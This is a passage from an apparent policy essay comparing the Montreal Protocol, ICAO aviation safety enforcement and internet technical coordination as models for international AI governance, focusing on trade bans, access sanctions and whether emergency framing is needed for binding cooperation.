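An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose there are 21 identical states. Complying costs a state 6, in more expensive refrigerants and new equipment, and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1 in avoided ozone loss. Joining therefore leaves a state 5 worse off however many others have joined, even though each state would get 15 if all joined and 0 if none did. Now suppose there is also a ban on trade between members and outsiders, which costs a state 1 for every trading partner it loses.

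| Other states that have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −15 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

If 10 others have joined, a new member gains 11 from their cuts and its own, loses 6 by complying and loses 10 in trade with the 10 states still outside, for a net of 11 − 6 − 10 = −5. An outsider gains 10 from the members' cuts and loses 10 in trade with them, for a net of 0. Staying out is better until 13 others have joined. After that, joining is better, and its advantage grows with every new member. Once all the states are in, none would gain by leaving.

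The ban hurts the first few states to join, so a treaty that relies on one also has to get past the tipping point. The Protocol's entry-into-force clause helped with this by binding nobody until at least eleven states, together representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified. In the example, a clause that delayed the treaty until 14 states had ratified would remove the risk of joining early.

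Sanctions often fail because they also hurt the states that impose them, but powerful firms in the treaty's member countries wanted this ban. Reinstein gave the example of small refrigerators. CFC substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well at the time, so a South Korean manufacturer still using CFCs could have taken over the American market. American producers facing the new limits needed protection from such competitors, so it was easy to believe that Washington would carry out the threat.

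According to Reinstein, every country eventually joined and nobody had to impose the restrictions. South Korea, the country he had most in mind, stayed away from Montreal and joined in 1992. That timing fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. The largest developing countries held out for something more.

### Time and money for developing countries

In 1987 industrialized countries accounted for about 90% of consumption. Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each limit, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. For China, with more than a billion people, that ceiling was over 300,000 tonnes, about as much as the United States used in 1986. If China and India had stayed outside the treaty and increased their use towards 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have offset much of the reduction made by other countries.

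Neither China nor India joined on the 1987 terms. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialized countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing ones. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrialized and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that manages the fund. *Expanding the Watch*, an article by the UN's weather agency, the WMO, lists three UN bodies and the World Bank among those that carry out the fund's projects. The fund also makes enforcement easier, because a government that expects another payment risks losing it by breaking the rules.

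### What the chemical companies wanted

CFCs were an easier target than most dangerous products. Few companies made them. The programmes that producers set up in late 1987 and early 1988 to test substitutes had thirteen founding members from around the world. Large producers had also studied alternatives during the first ozone controversy in the 1970s. American firms had another reason to want a treaty, since they feared domestic rules that would bind only them.

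DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, may have had a commercial motive for supporting limits, because its substitutes were more expensive and needed a rule to stop customers from buying CFCs. Many people at the time suspected it of using the treaty to create a market. Reinstein remembered the talks as partly a trade contest between companies in a position to move into substitutes and those lagging behind, such as Britain's ICI.

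Scholars and participants disagree about whether DuPont led governments or followed them. The political scientist Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that it led. In 1986 DuPont supported an international cap on the growth of emissions, which broke the industry's united front. In March 1988, shortly after a NASA panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, the company endorsed a complete phase-out. DuPont's managers said the science had persuaded them. Falkner replies that the panel's evidence was not conclusive and did not require any particular policy, and that DuPont could have defended the 1987 limits as a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs continued to do. By 1989, when the European Community and President Bush backed a phase-out by 2000, the major producers had already committed to one.

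Reinstein, by contrast, argued that the 1987 treaty signalled to industry that it should prepare substitutes, and that the move to a full phase-out in 1990 showed the signal had worked. DuPont's research spending gives this view some support. The company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s but revived the programme only in 1986, when new regulation looked likely. After the signing, it committed more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

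The order of events suggests that each side is right about a different period. DuPont's 1986 proposal would have let emissions rise to a ceiling, while by that November the State Department had authorized its negotiators to seek cuts of up to 95%. Before Montreal, then, the company favored weaker limits than its own government did. In 1988 it went further than most governments, but by then a treaty guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink.

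Germany followed a similar sequence. After a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, Hoechst, the country's biggest CFC producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988. The following April it set a target of 1995. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its turnover, and Falkner thinks its managers did not want more bad publicity for so little money. The German government then pressed for a 1995 deadline across the European Community.

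Changes in CFC use varied across industries more than the treaty alone can explain. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not do without CFC-113, which the Defense Department had tried to shield from the first cut. The American military, their largest customer, required CFC solvents. In 1988 AT&T and a partner announced a cleaning agent derived from natural products, and other firms found ways to skip the cleaning step. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies, which had close ties to the chemical producers, waited for them to supply a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

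Working so closely with industry had a drawback. Producers promoted HCFCs, which still destroy some ozone, and HFCs, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner notes that industry and officials largely ignored warnings that these substitutes might need regulating too. The parties later had to phase out HCFCs, and in 2016 they agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs.

### What happens when a member breaks the rules

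The trade ban applies to states outside the Protocol. For members that fail to meet their obligations, the parties adopted a procedure under Article 8 that begins with help. Each government reports its production and trade every year. The government concerned, another party or the Secretariat can refer a problem to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which looks for a solution and makes recommendations. The full meeting of parties can then offer aid, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty, including trading rights. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties supported international aid for Russia but asked it to restrict its exports. With foreign funding, Russia closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000.

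This system depends on governments knowing and reporting what their factories do. It faced a much harder test in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was apparently making CFC-11 again. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Natural processes remove CFC-11 from the air at a fairly well-known rate, so scientists can estimate emissions from how fast its concentration falls. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and saw signs that the source was in eastern Asia.

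In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues published measurements from island stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. They used weather models to trace bursts of polluted air back to their origin, and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Nobody has located all of the rest, partly because much of the world has no station close enough to detect it.

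Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and expanded their own monitoring. The parties asked their expert panels to investigate but imposed no trade sanctions on China. Later measurements showed that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. This was close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average.

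The limit held, but only after about six years of undetected cheating, which scientists caught with instruments that were not part of the treaty's reporting system. Firms did the cheating, and no one has shown that a government ordered it. Beijing could restore compliance by enforcing its own law against small manufacturers, which is much easier than giving up something a government itself wants. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the Protocol would handle a major power that openly defied it.

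### The ozone layer today

WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was much bigger, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the seventh-largest area in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). NOAA scientists attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. They estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, and they still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

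The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies remain in place, ozone will return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

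The ozone layer could take longer to recover because the Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that little would leak and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Communications* that found feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6% escaping rather than the expected 0.5%. At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years.

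### Where alarm mattered

The adjustment rule, trade ban, grace period and expert reviews all fit risk framing. They were in the 1987 text, which governments agreed before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Reinstein's reasons for the trade ban were commercial. The adjustment rule and expert reviews suit an uncertain danger, since governments could accept moderate cuts knowing they could tighten them as evidence came in.

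Alarm may have sped up the deeper cuts of 1990 and 1992, but the adjustment rule let the parties turn concern into binding limits within months, and the companies had already told them that a phase-out was possible. Alarm's effect on the Multilateral Fund is harder to judge. It may well have made governments more willing to pay, but China and India had a strong bargaining position regardless.

The numerical example allows a rough comparison of alarm and the trade ban. Suppose alarm leads every government to value each state's cut at 3 instead of 1. Without the ban, joining still costs a state 3 more than it gains, so nobody joins. With the ban, alarm lowers the tipping point only from 13 other members to 12. Alarm would have to raise the value above 6, the full cost of complying, before a state would join alone. Different numbers would give different thresholds, but a trade penalty that grows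 with membership can bring in states whose leaders are not alarmed.

A lack of urgency may now be harming monitoring and funding. In September, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. They responded to evidence of another gap between reported and observed emissions, this time of the greenhouse gas HFC-23, by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily. They gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over, although allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) had reported an expert estimate that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion.

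## Civil aviation: safety rules enforced through access to airspace

In civil aviation, governments regularly shut out foreign airlines whose countries fail to meet common safety standards, whereas no government ever had to impose the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, which some writers propose as a model for AI. States change their laws to meet these standards, with little talk of survival, although it is not obvious that the standards are binding, since a state may lawfully decline to follow most of them. The same states have also used ICAO to write treaties on hijacking and on shooting down airliners, in far more urgent language, so the effects of urgent and routine framing can be compared within a single field.

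### How a safety standard binds a state

The Chicago Convention, formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), came into force in April 1947. Article 1 gives every state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a scheduled international flight needs the permission of each state it enters. Most of the enforcement described below consists of withholding that permission.

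In Article 37, members promise to cooperate towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. ICAO's Council, a body of 36 member states, sets the detailed standards, each of which needs a two-thirds vote. The Council then sends the new standard to all members, and it takes effect within three months, or on a later date the Council sets, unless a majority of members register disapproval. *Regional aviation safety organisations* (Ratajczyk, 2014) reports that a majority had never blocked a standard by the end of 2013.

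A single state can still opt out of a standard under Article 38 if it finds compliance impracticable or considers it necessary to do something different. The state must notify ICAO, and ICAO must tell every other member. ICAO therefore describes its standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that a standard binds each state that has not notified a difference. States cannot opt out of the Convention's rules of the air over the high seas, where Article 12 applies them directly.

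The treaty itself imposes ordinary legal obligations, such as licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Its annexes, which contain more than ten thousand standards and recommended practices, are much less binding. States have no duty to follow the recommended practices and can opt out of nearly all the standards, as long as they give notice. Many opt out without doing so. Ratajczyk reports that at the end of 2013 over 70% of members had no working system for identifying and reporting their departures from the standards. In audits between 2005 and 2010, states properly completed only 49% of the checklists on which they were supposed to record their compliance. Other governments therefore cannot safely assume that a state complies with a standard just because it has not given notice otherwise.

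Under Article 33, a state must recognize another member's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a state opts out by notifying ICAO that it trains its pilots less than the standard requires, it breaks no rule, but other states no longer have to let those pilots in. This happened between two rich countries when ICAO's age limit for pilots was sixty. Britain allowed older pilots to fly, and France sometimes refused to let a British flight use its airspace if one of the pilots was over the limit.

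The earlier Paris Convention of 1919 was stricter. Its technical annexes bound every member, and a three-quarters vote was enough to change them. The United States and the Soviet Union both stayed out. Ratajczyk argues that the Chicago Convention's right to opt out of its standards helped it win almost universal membership, though critics often call that right its great weakness. Politics after the First World War also kept states out of the Paris Convention, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

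### Closing the airspace

The Convention contains few penalties. If an airline defies a final ruling in a dispute, Article 87 obliges members to keep it out of their airspace, and Article 88 suspends the votes of a state in default. Neither article does much about a government that fails to inspect its airlines. The United States and later the European Union set up their own schemes because they were dissatisfied with ICAO's enforcement.

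In January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began work the following year on a way to deal with unsafe foreign airlines, and launched a formal programme in August 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, inspectors usually spend about a week with a country's aviation authority. They check whether the authority meets ICAO's standards on eight elements, which range from basic legislation and staff training to inspections and the correction of safety problems. They do not assess individual airlines. A country that passes on all eight elements goes into Category 1. Before a country that fails any of them is put in Category 2, its officials can show in talks what they have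 fixed.

In May 2021, the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2, which meant, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News*, that its laws or regulations were inadequate for effective oversight of its airlines. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored its Category 1 rating later that year. Nobody had declared an emergency, and Mexico had no treaty obligation to satisfy the FAA, but its airlines wanted to grow in their most important foreign market.

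A freeze like this has no effect on the first day, but its effect grows every year. If a country's airlines fly to the United States 100 times a week and would have expanded by 10% a year, they would have reached 121 weekly flights after two years, 21 more than the freeze allows. The freeze has no effect on a country whose airlines neither fly to the United States nor plan to. The FAA has stopped listing some countries whose airlines no longer serve the United States and whose officials no longer deal with the agency. The penalty therefore works best on countries with growing international traffic, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous airlines.

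The European Union bans airlines outright. *A Place on the List* (Pierobon, 2016) traces the policy to crashes in the early 2000s that killed Europeans on airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. The European Commission found inadequate safety oversight in every case, and a regulation adopted in December 2005 created a public list of banned airlines. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline certified by a particular country. *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* (Wood, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the list had 154 banned airlines, and that the EU judged safety oversight inadequate in 16 countries.

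*Checking the List* (Werfelman 2010) reported that many other countries also exclude the airlines on the list, so the ban reaches beyond Europe. The Commission, quoted in Airport Technology, says the threat of listing leads countries to fix problems in advance. That is plausible, though the Commission runs the list and has an interest in saying so. Actual bans can take a long time to work. The EU first banned Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and, Travel Tomorrow reported, removed them all from the list in June 2026 after reforms in Kyrgyzstan. Mexico needed about two years. Kyrgyzstan probably took longer because its airlines had much less business to lose.

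Both schemes measure foreign airlines against ICAO's standards, even though American and European rules are often stricter. The EU's safety agency once proposed extra requirements for foreign airlines but dropped the idea after airlines objected that it conflicted with the Chicago Convention. Relying on ICAO's standards makes the sanctions easier to defend as enforcement of rules that every member helped make. The sanctions are still unequal, as Hathaway and Shapiro observed of exclusion in general, because the United States and the EU can punish Kyrgyzstan this way while Kyrgyzstan can do little to them.

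Access sanctions also fail once there is no access left to withdraw. In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU and the United States closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so they could no longer threaten to do so over safety violations. Russia then let its airlines keep flying hundreds of leased foreign aircraft by entering them in its own register, although under Article 18 of the Convention an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state. At the end of 2024, according to ICAO (2025), Russia was one of six states with an unresolved "significant safety concern", the organization's term for an oversight failure that creates an immediate risk.

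### Compliance and accidents

ICAO has run its own audits since 1999. The auditors ask each government a standard set of questions about its laws, staff and inspections. ICAO then scores the country by the percentage of applicable questions it answered satisfactorily. By the start of 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states.

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the worldwide average was 69% in 2025, up from 67.71% at the end of 2024. Governments were weakest at resolving safety problems they had already identified, keeping enough qualified technical staff and carrying out continuing inspections. At the end of 2024, governments averaged 57.14% on resolving known problems. Among the subjects auditors cover, accident investigation was lowest, at 56.05%.

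These weaknesses fit the distinction between coordination and collaboration problems. Radio procedures, runway markings and the rules on which aircraft gives way are mostly coordination problems, because a pilot who ignores them is in immediate danger. Paying inspectors, and grounding a national airline when they find problems, are collaboration problems, because they cost money and lose political goodwill, and a government can neglect them for years before anything happens. States do worst on this kind of work, which is also what the American and European schemes mainly assess. Some governments would no doubt do better if they had more money and engineers, which is why ICAO also offers technical help.

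When ICAO compared audits from 2022 to 2024 with earlier results, it found that 25 scores had risen, by an average of about 11 percentage points, and 17 had fallen, by an average of 17 points. A country that has built a decent system has to keep funding it to maintain its standard.

Flying has become much safer in the meantime. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* cites figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a 37.5% drop in the rate. Single years are a poor guide to the trend. By ICAO's count, the rate fell from 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. ICAO (2025) recorded only 72 deaths for 2023.

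Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of audits or bans on crashes, so their share of the improvement is unknown. ICAO compared the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection based on the lowest accident ratio of the previous 25 years, and found that the actual number had fallen steadily while traffic grew. But aircraft, pilot training and warning systems were improving at the same time, and ICAO lists the audits as only one of several causes. The European Commission (2019) evaluated its list and concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs, but that is not an estimate of accidents prevented.

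Measuring whether an American downgrade reduces fatal accidents would be hard because they are so rare. At the worldwide rate for 2024, a country with 300,000 departures a year would expect one about every 12 years. If a downgrade halved the risk, the interval would become about 25 years, and researchers would need decades of records, or a large group of similar countries, to distinguish the improvement from luck. There is therefore considerably better evidence that access sanctions change what governments do than that they save lives.

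### Routine politics or a series of small emergencies?

Governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in late 1944, during the Second World War. Its preamble says that the abuse of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security". Someone who believes that binding cooperation needs emergency framing could reasonably cite both this wording and the wartime timing.

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes all state aircraft, which it defines as those used in military, customs and police services. Members promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. The Convention does not limit how many bombers a state may build. Article 89 also releases a state from the Convention's restrictions in war, or after it has declared a national emergency and notified the Council.

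Governments had also considered plans that took the security threat much more seriously. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, France proposed international control of civil aviation, because a country could quickly turn its airliners into bombers. At Chicago, Australia and New Zealand argued for international ownership of the main air routes. Both plans failed, but they asked states to give up far more than common safety rules did, so their failure can't be blamed on how they were framed. The main dispute at Chicago was commercial. The Americans, who expected to have the most aircraft after the war, wanted open competition on international routes, while the British wanted an international body to divide the traffic. Delegates left most of that dispute unsettled and agreed on the technical rules.

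The Soviet Union pulled out of the conference just before it began and did not join ICAO until 1970. For more than twenty years the safety system grew without one of the two superpowers, so it is poor evidence of what military rivals will accept from each other. By the time the Soviet Union joined, it had commercial reasons to, since direct flights between Moscow and New York had started in 1968 under a US-Soviet agreement.

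The better argument for emergency framing is that these measures followed crashes. The American assessments followed the Avianca accident, the European list followed the crash deaths of 2004 and 2005, and ICAO says that rising accident numbers in the 1980s and 1990s led to its audits. Perhaps aviation safety has been a series of small emergencies, each of which led governments to adopt a rule they would otherwise have put off.

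Regulators do act fast when they think an aircraft may be unsafe. In March 2019, authorities in most major markets, including the United States, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of a crash in Ethiopia, the model's second in five months. The officials treated this as an emergency, but they did not claim that a nation's survival was at stake. They used powers they already had, applied them to one type of aircraft, and let it fly again once they had approved the repairs.

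New international standards take longer. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared with 239 people on board in March 2014. In November 2015, the ICAO Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans, and gave them until November 2018 to comply. The disappearance put tracking on the agenda, and committees then spent years on technical detail and cost. Accident investigation also resembles what Corry calls risk, because investigators look for the conditions that allowed a crash and recommend changes to them. Crashes explain when many rules were made, and most of what governments did afterward fits risk framing.

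Aviation is still a weaker counterexample than ozone. States gained a great deal from the system and gave up little to join it, and much of it solves coordination problems that need no enforcement. National oversight does need enforcement, and it shows that restricting access to airspace can hold states to a costly standard without emergency framing. The Convention does not refute the narrower claim that emergency framing is needed for technologies with military value, because it excludes military aircraft.

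### Hijacking, sabotage and the shooting down of airliners

Governments used stronger language about deliberate attacks. Between 1949 and 1985, bombs and other explosions aboard aircraft killed over 1,500 people in nearly 90 incidents, according to figures Cuéllar cites in *Past as Prologue*. In the 1970s, criminal acts against aviation killed 1,255 people, and more than 33,000 were taken hostage.

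The word "security" can mislead here because in aviation it means protection against deliberate harm. The treaties referred to danger to passengers, air services and public confidence in flying, but not to any threat to a state's existence. The preamble to the 1970 hijacking convention does mention an "urgent need" to punish offenders. These agreements are therefore a fair test of urgent language about an enemy, but only a partial test of security framing.

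| Agreement | Main duty | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Convention | Return a hijacked aircraft to its commander | September 1963 | December 1969 |
| Hague Convention | Prosecute hijackers or extradite them | December 1970 | October 1971 |
| Montreal Convention | Prosecute or extradite people who sabotage aircraft or navigation equipment | September 1971 | January 1973 |
| Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention | Refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight | May 1984 | October 1998 |
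| A typical ICAO safety standard | Meet the standard or notify a difference | By a two-thirds vote of the Council | Within about three months, or on a later date set by the Council |

Alarm seems to have sped up the Hague Convention. The Tokyo Convention took six years to come into force, at a time when most governments saw hijacking as a minor problem. In September 1970 Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners and blew up three of them, empty, on an airstrip in Jordan. Governments adopted the Hague Convention three months later, and it came into force within another ten months. They could move that fast partly because ICAO's lawyers had prepared a draft earlier that year, before the attacks.

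The amendment on shooting down airliners, Article 3 bis, had a different history. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's Assembly unanimously adopted the amendment eight months later, but governments took more than fourteen years to provide the 102 ratifications it needed. Many lawyers thought it only restated existing law, which may have reduced the urgency. Meanwhile, in July 1985, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific so that controllers could warn each other about a lost airliner. This modest technical agreement was ready to use long before the amendment became law.

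The hijacking and sabotage conventions impose stricter legal obligations than the safety standards do. They have no equivalent of Article 38, and a party that catches a hijacker must prosecute or extradite. But they contain no penalty for a government that shelters one. Several governments wanted to add sanctions, but a 1973 conference in Rome failed to agree on any, even though hijackings were still frequent. Some states sympathized with the hijackers' causes, and others did not want to give outsiders a right to sanction their governments.

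The large Western economies filled the gap by withholding landing rights, a tool they later used to enforce safety rules. The G7 countries denied Afghanistan landing rights in 1982 because it had neither prosecuted nor extradited the hijackers of a Pakistani airliner. Cuéllar adds that the threat of losing landing rights helped persuade South Africa to prosecute mercenaries who had hijacked an aircraft after a failed coup in the Seychelles. Some governments complied only when their airlines stood to lose access, however urgently governments had described the danger.

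Attacks on aviation later declined. Cuéllar thinks the treaties probably contributed, along with better practices and technology at airports, but nobody can say by how much. Article 3 bis has a worse record. A Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and in 2025 the ICAO Council held Russia responsible for a breach of international air law. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176. The article is meant to restrain military decisions, which the Convention otherwise does not regulate, and no restriction on access to airspace has so far been strong enough to enforce it.

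Since 1974 ICAO has also had an annex of security standards, covering matters such as passenger screening and access to airports. States can notify differences from these standards in the usual way, and ICAO has audited states' compliance since 2002. At the end of 2024, ICAO put average compliance with the security standards at 70.65% and the average safety score at 67.71%. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough and the small gap means little, but the urgency that led to the security standards has not produced dramatically better compliance.

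Governments were also more reluctant to let the security auditors in. Between 2022 and 2024 they had 34 security activities postponed, compared with 10 safety activities. At the end of that period, 24 significant security concerns remained unresolved in 11 states, compared with nine safety concerns in six. ICAO posts the security concerns on a restricted website because attackers could use them, so passengers and journalists can't press a government to fix them as they can when the FAA publishes a downgrade.

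## Internet technical coordination: compliance without a treaty

Unlike civil aviation's safety rules, the internet's basic technical rules have no treaty behind them. Engineers write them, private organizations keep the records that make them work, and networks in rival countries follow them although no government has promised to. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, recommend two decades of international cyber policy as a guide for AI, partly because both technologies change so fast. Most of the internet's rules came out of routine technical meetings, which suggests that cooperation can happen without emergency framing. They count against the claim that binding cooperation requires such framing only if somebody accepted a binding limit, which is much less obvious here than it was for CFCs or airlines.

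### Who coordinates what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that first met in 1986, writes most of the internet's core protocols, the shared rules that let machines from different makers exchange data. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the group has participants but no members, so it has no clear way to decide who could vote. To gauge opinion in a meeting, a chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against a proposal.

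The group decides by "rough consensus". Suppose engineers have to choose between data formats A and B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, some will object, and asking the same about B may well bring more objections. Resnick advises asking instead whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. If an objector has found a real technical fault, the group should change the design. But if the group has properly considered the objection and decided the fault isn't worth fixing, the chair can still declare rough consensus, and the objector can appeal. Headcounts don't decide the outcome, so a hundred people may favour a proposal without reaching consensus if the five who oppose it have raised a problem that nobody has answered.

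The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, keeps Internet names and numbers unique. If two companies could both sell the same web address, a visitor might end up at either site. ICANN is responsible for a set of record-keeping tasks called the IANA functions, after the older Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. These include managing the root zone, a master list of top-level domains such as .com and .cn, and allocating large blocks of addresses to five regional registries. The registries pass addresses on to the companies, universities and agencies that run networks. These operators have to tell each other which addresses they can reach.

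### How one standard spread

Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which no government had to ratify. Kirk Lougheed of Cisco and Yakov Rekhter of IBM sketched it on napkins over lunch at an IETF meeting in Texas in January 1989, and the IETF published the design that June. A fourth version followed in 1994 because the internet's growth required a more compact way to list addresses. Engineers revised that version in 2006, after four equipment makers had reported in detail on how their software handled it, and networks still use it.

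Suppose a university in Jakarta receives a block of addresses. Its router announces the block to neighbouring networks, each neighbour adds its own number and passes the announcement on, and within minutes routers around the world have a path to the university. If the university used its own protocol instead, its neighbours couldn't read the announcement and almost nobody could reach it from the moment it switched. This is self-enforcement in Stein's strict sense, because officials don't have to decide to cut the university off, as they do to close an airspace.

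Self-enforcement is much weaker when networks can ignore a standard and stay connected. In 1995 the IETF published IPv6, which was meant to replace IPv4 and supplies far more addresses. Three decades later many networks still rely on IPv4 because it connects them to almost everyone they want to reach.

### The end of American oversight

The US government kept a formal role in this coordination until 2016, as a legacy of the internet's military origins. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for the internet's main forerunner, the ARPANET, and for the early record-keeping that became IANA. The government had created ARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, so fear of the Soviet Union helped to pay for the internet, and a proponent of emergency framing could cite this. But ARPANET's managers mostly wanted researchers to share expensive computers, and foreign networks adopted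 its protocols later because they wanted to connect. The closest thing to compulsion was in January 1983, when the Defense Department made computers on the ARPANET switch to the protocols that the internet still uses. It could do this without another state's consent because it controlled the network.

After ICANN was created in 1998, it performed the IANA functions under a contract with the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). ICANN processed requests to change the root zone, NTIA approved them, and the company Verisign entered them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* concluded that the contract arguably gave the U.S. government more influence over the domain name system than any other government.

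NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, less than a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. It ruled out any plan that would put another government or an intergovernmental body in charge. NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) described the handover as part of a nearly 20-year effort to privatize the domain name system. The contract expired on 1 October 2016. Since then, an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers has performed the IANA functions (Digital Watch, *IANA stewardship transition*, 2016). Verisign still maintains the root zone, but now does so under a contract with ICANN (NTIA, 2016).

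The most alarming language in this episode came from people who wanted to stop the transfer. Senator Ted Cruz warned that it would hand power over the internet to authoritarian governments, and four states sued to block it. A federal judge in Texas denied their request the day before the contract expired. Domain names and IP addresses kept working, which suggests that networks had not been cooperating because of American authority. The United States still has some influence because ICANN is subject to American law.

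### Is any of it binding?

The closest thing to a binding treaty in Internet coordination is a set of enforceable contracts between ICANN and the companies that run generic domains such as .com, .info and .biz. A company that breaks its contract can face arbitration or lose the domain. These contracts put duties on companies, not states. ICANN has much less power over the registries that run country domains. Many have only exchanged letters with it, and some have close ties to their own governments.

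If a government ordered its networks to abandon BGP, they would drop off the internet, but the government would break no treaty and no other state would have to act. BGP is therefore not a binding limit, though in practice it probably constrains networks more than many treaties constrain governments. Standards that a network can ignore while staying connected, such as IPv6, are voluntary in practice too.

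ICANN could in principle impose an access sanction by deleting a country's domain from the root zone. In 2022, while Western governments were closing their airspace to Russian airlines, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused within days, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it did not take sides. It also had a practical reason to refuse. The root zone is useful because everyone relies on the same one, and governments that fear expulsion have a reason to build their own. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 to prepare for running its part of the internet separately.

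### Routing security and the temptation to free-ride

Under BGP, a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, and neighbouring networks may accept the announcement. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) calls this serious weakness "trust by default". In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, under government orders to block YouTube, announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad, and because routers choose the most specific route available, much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours and was dropped there.

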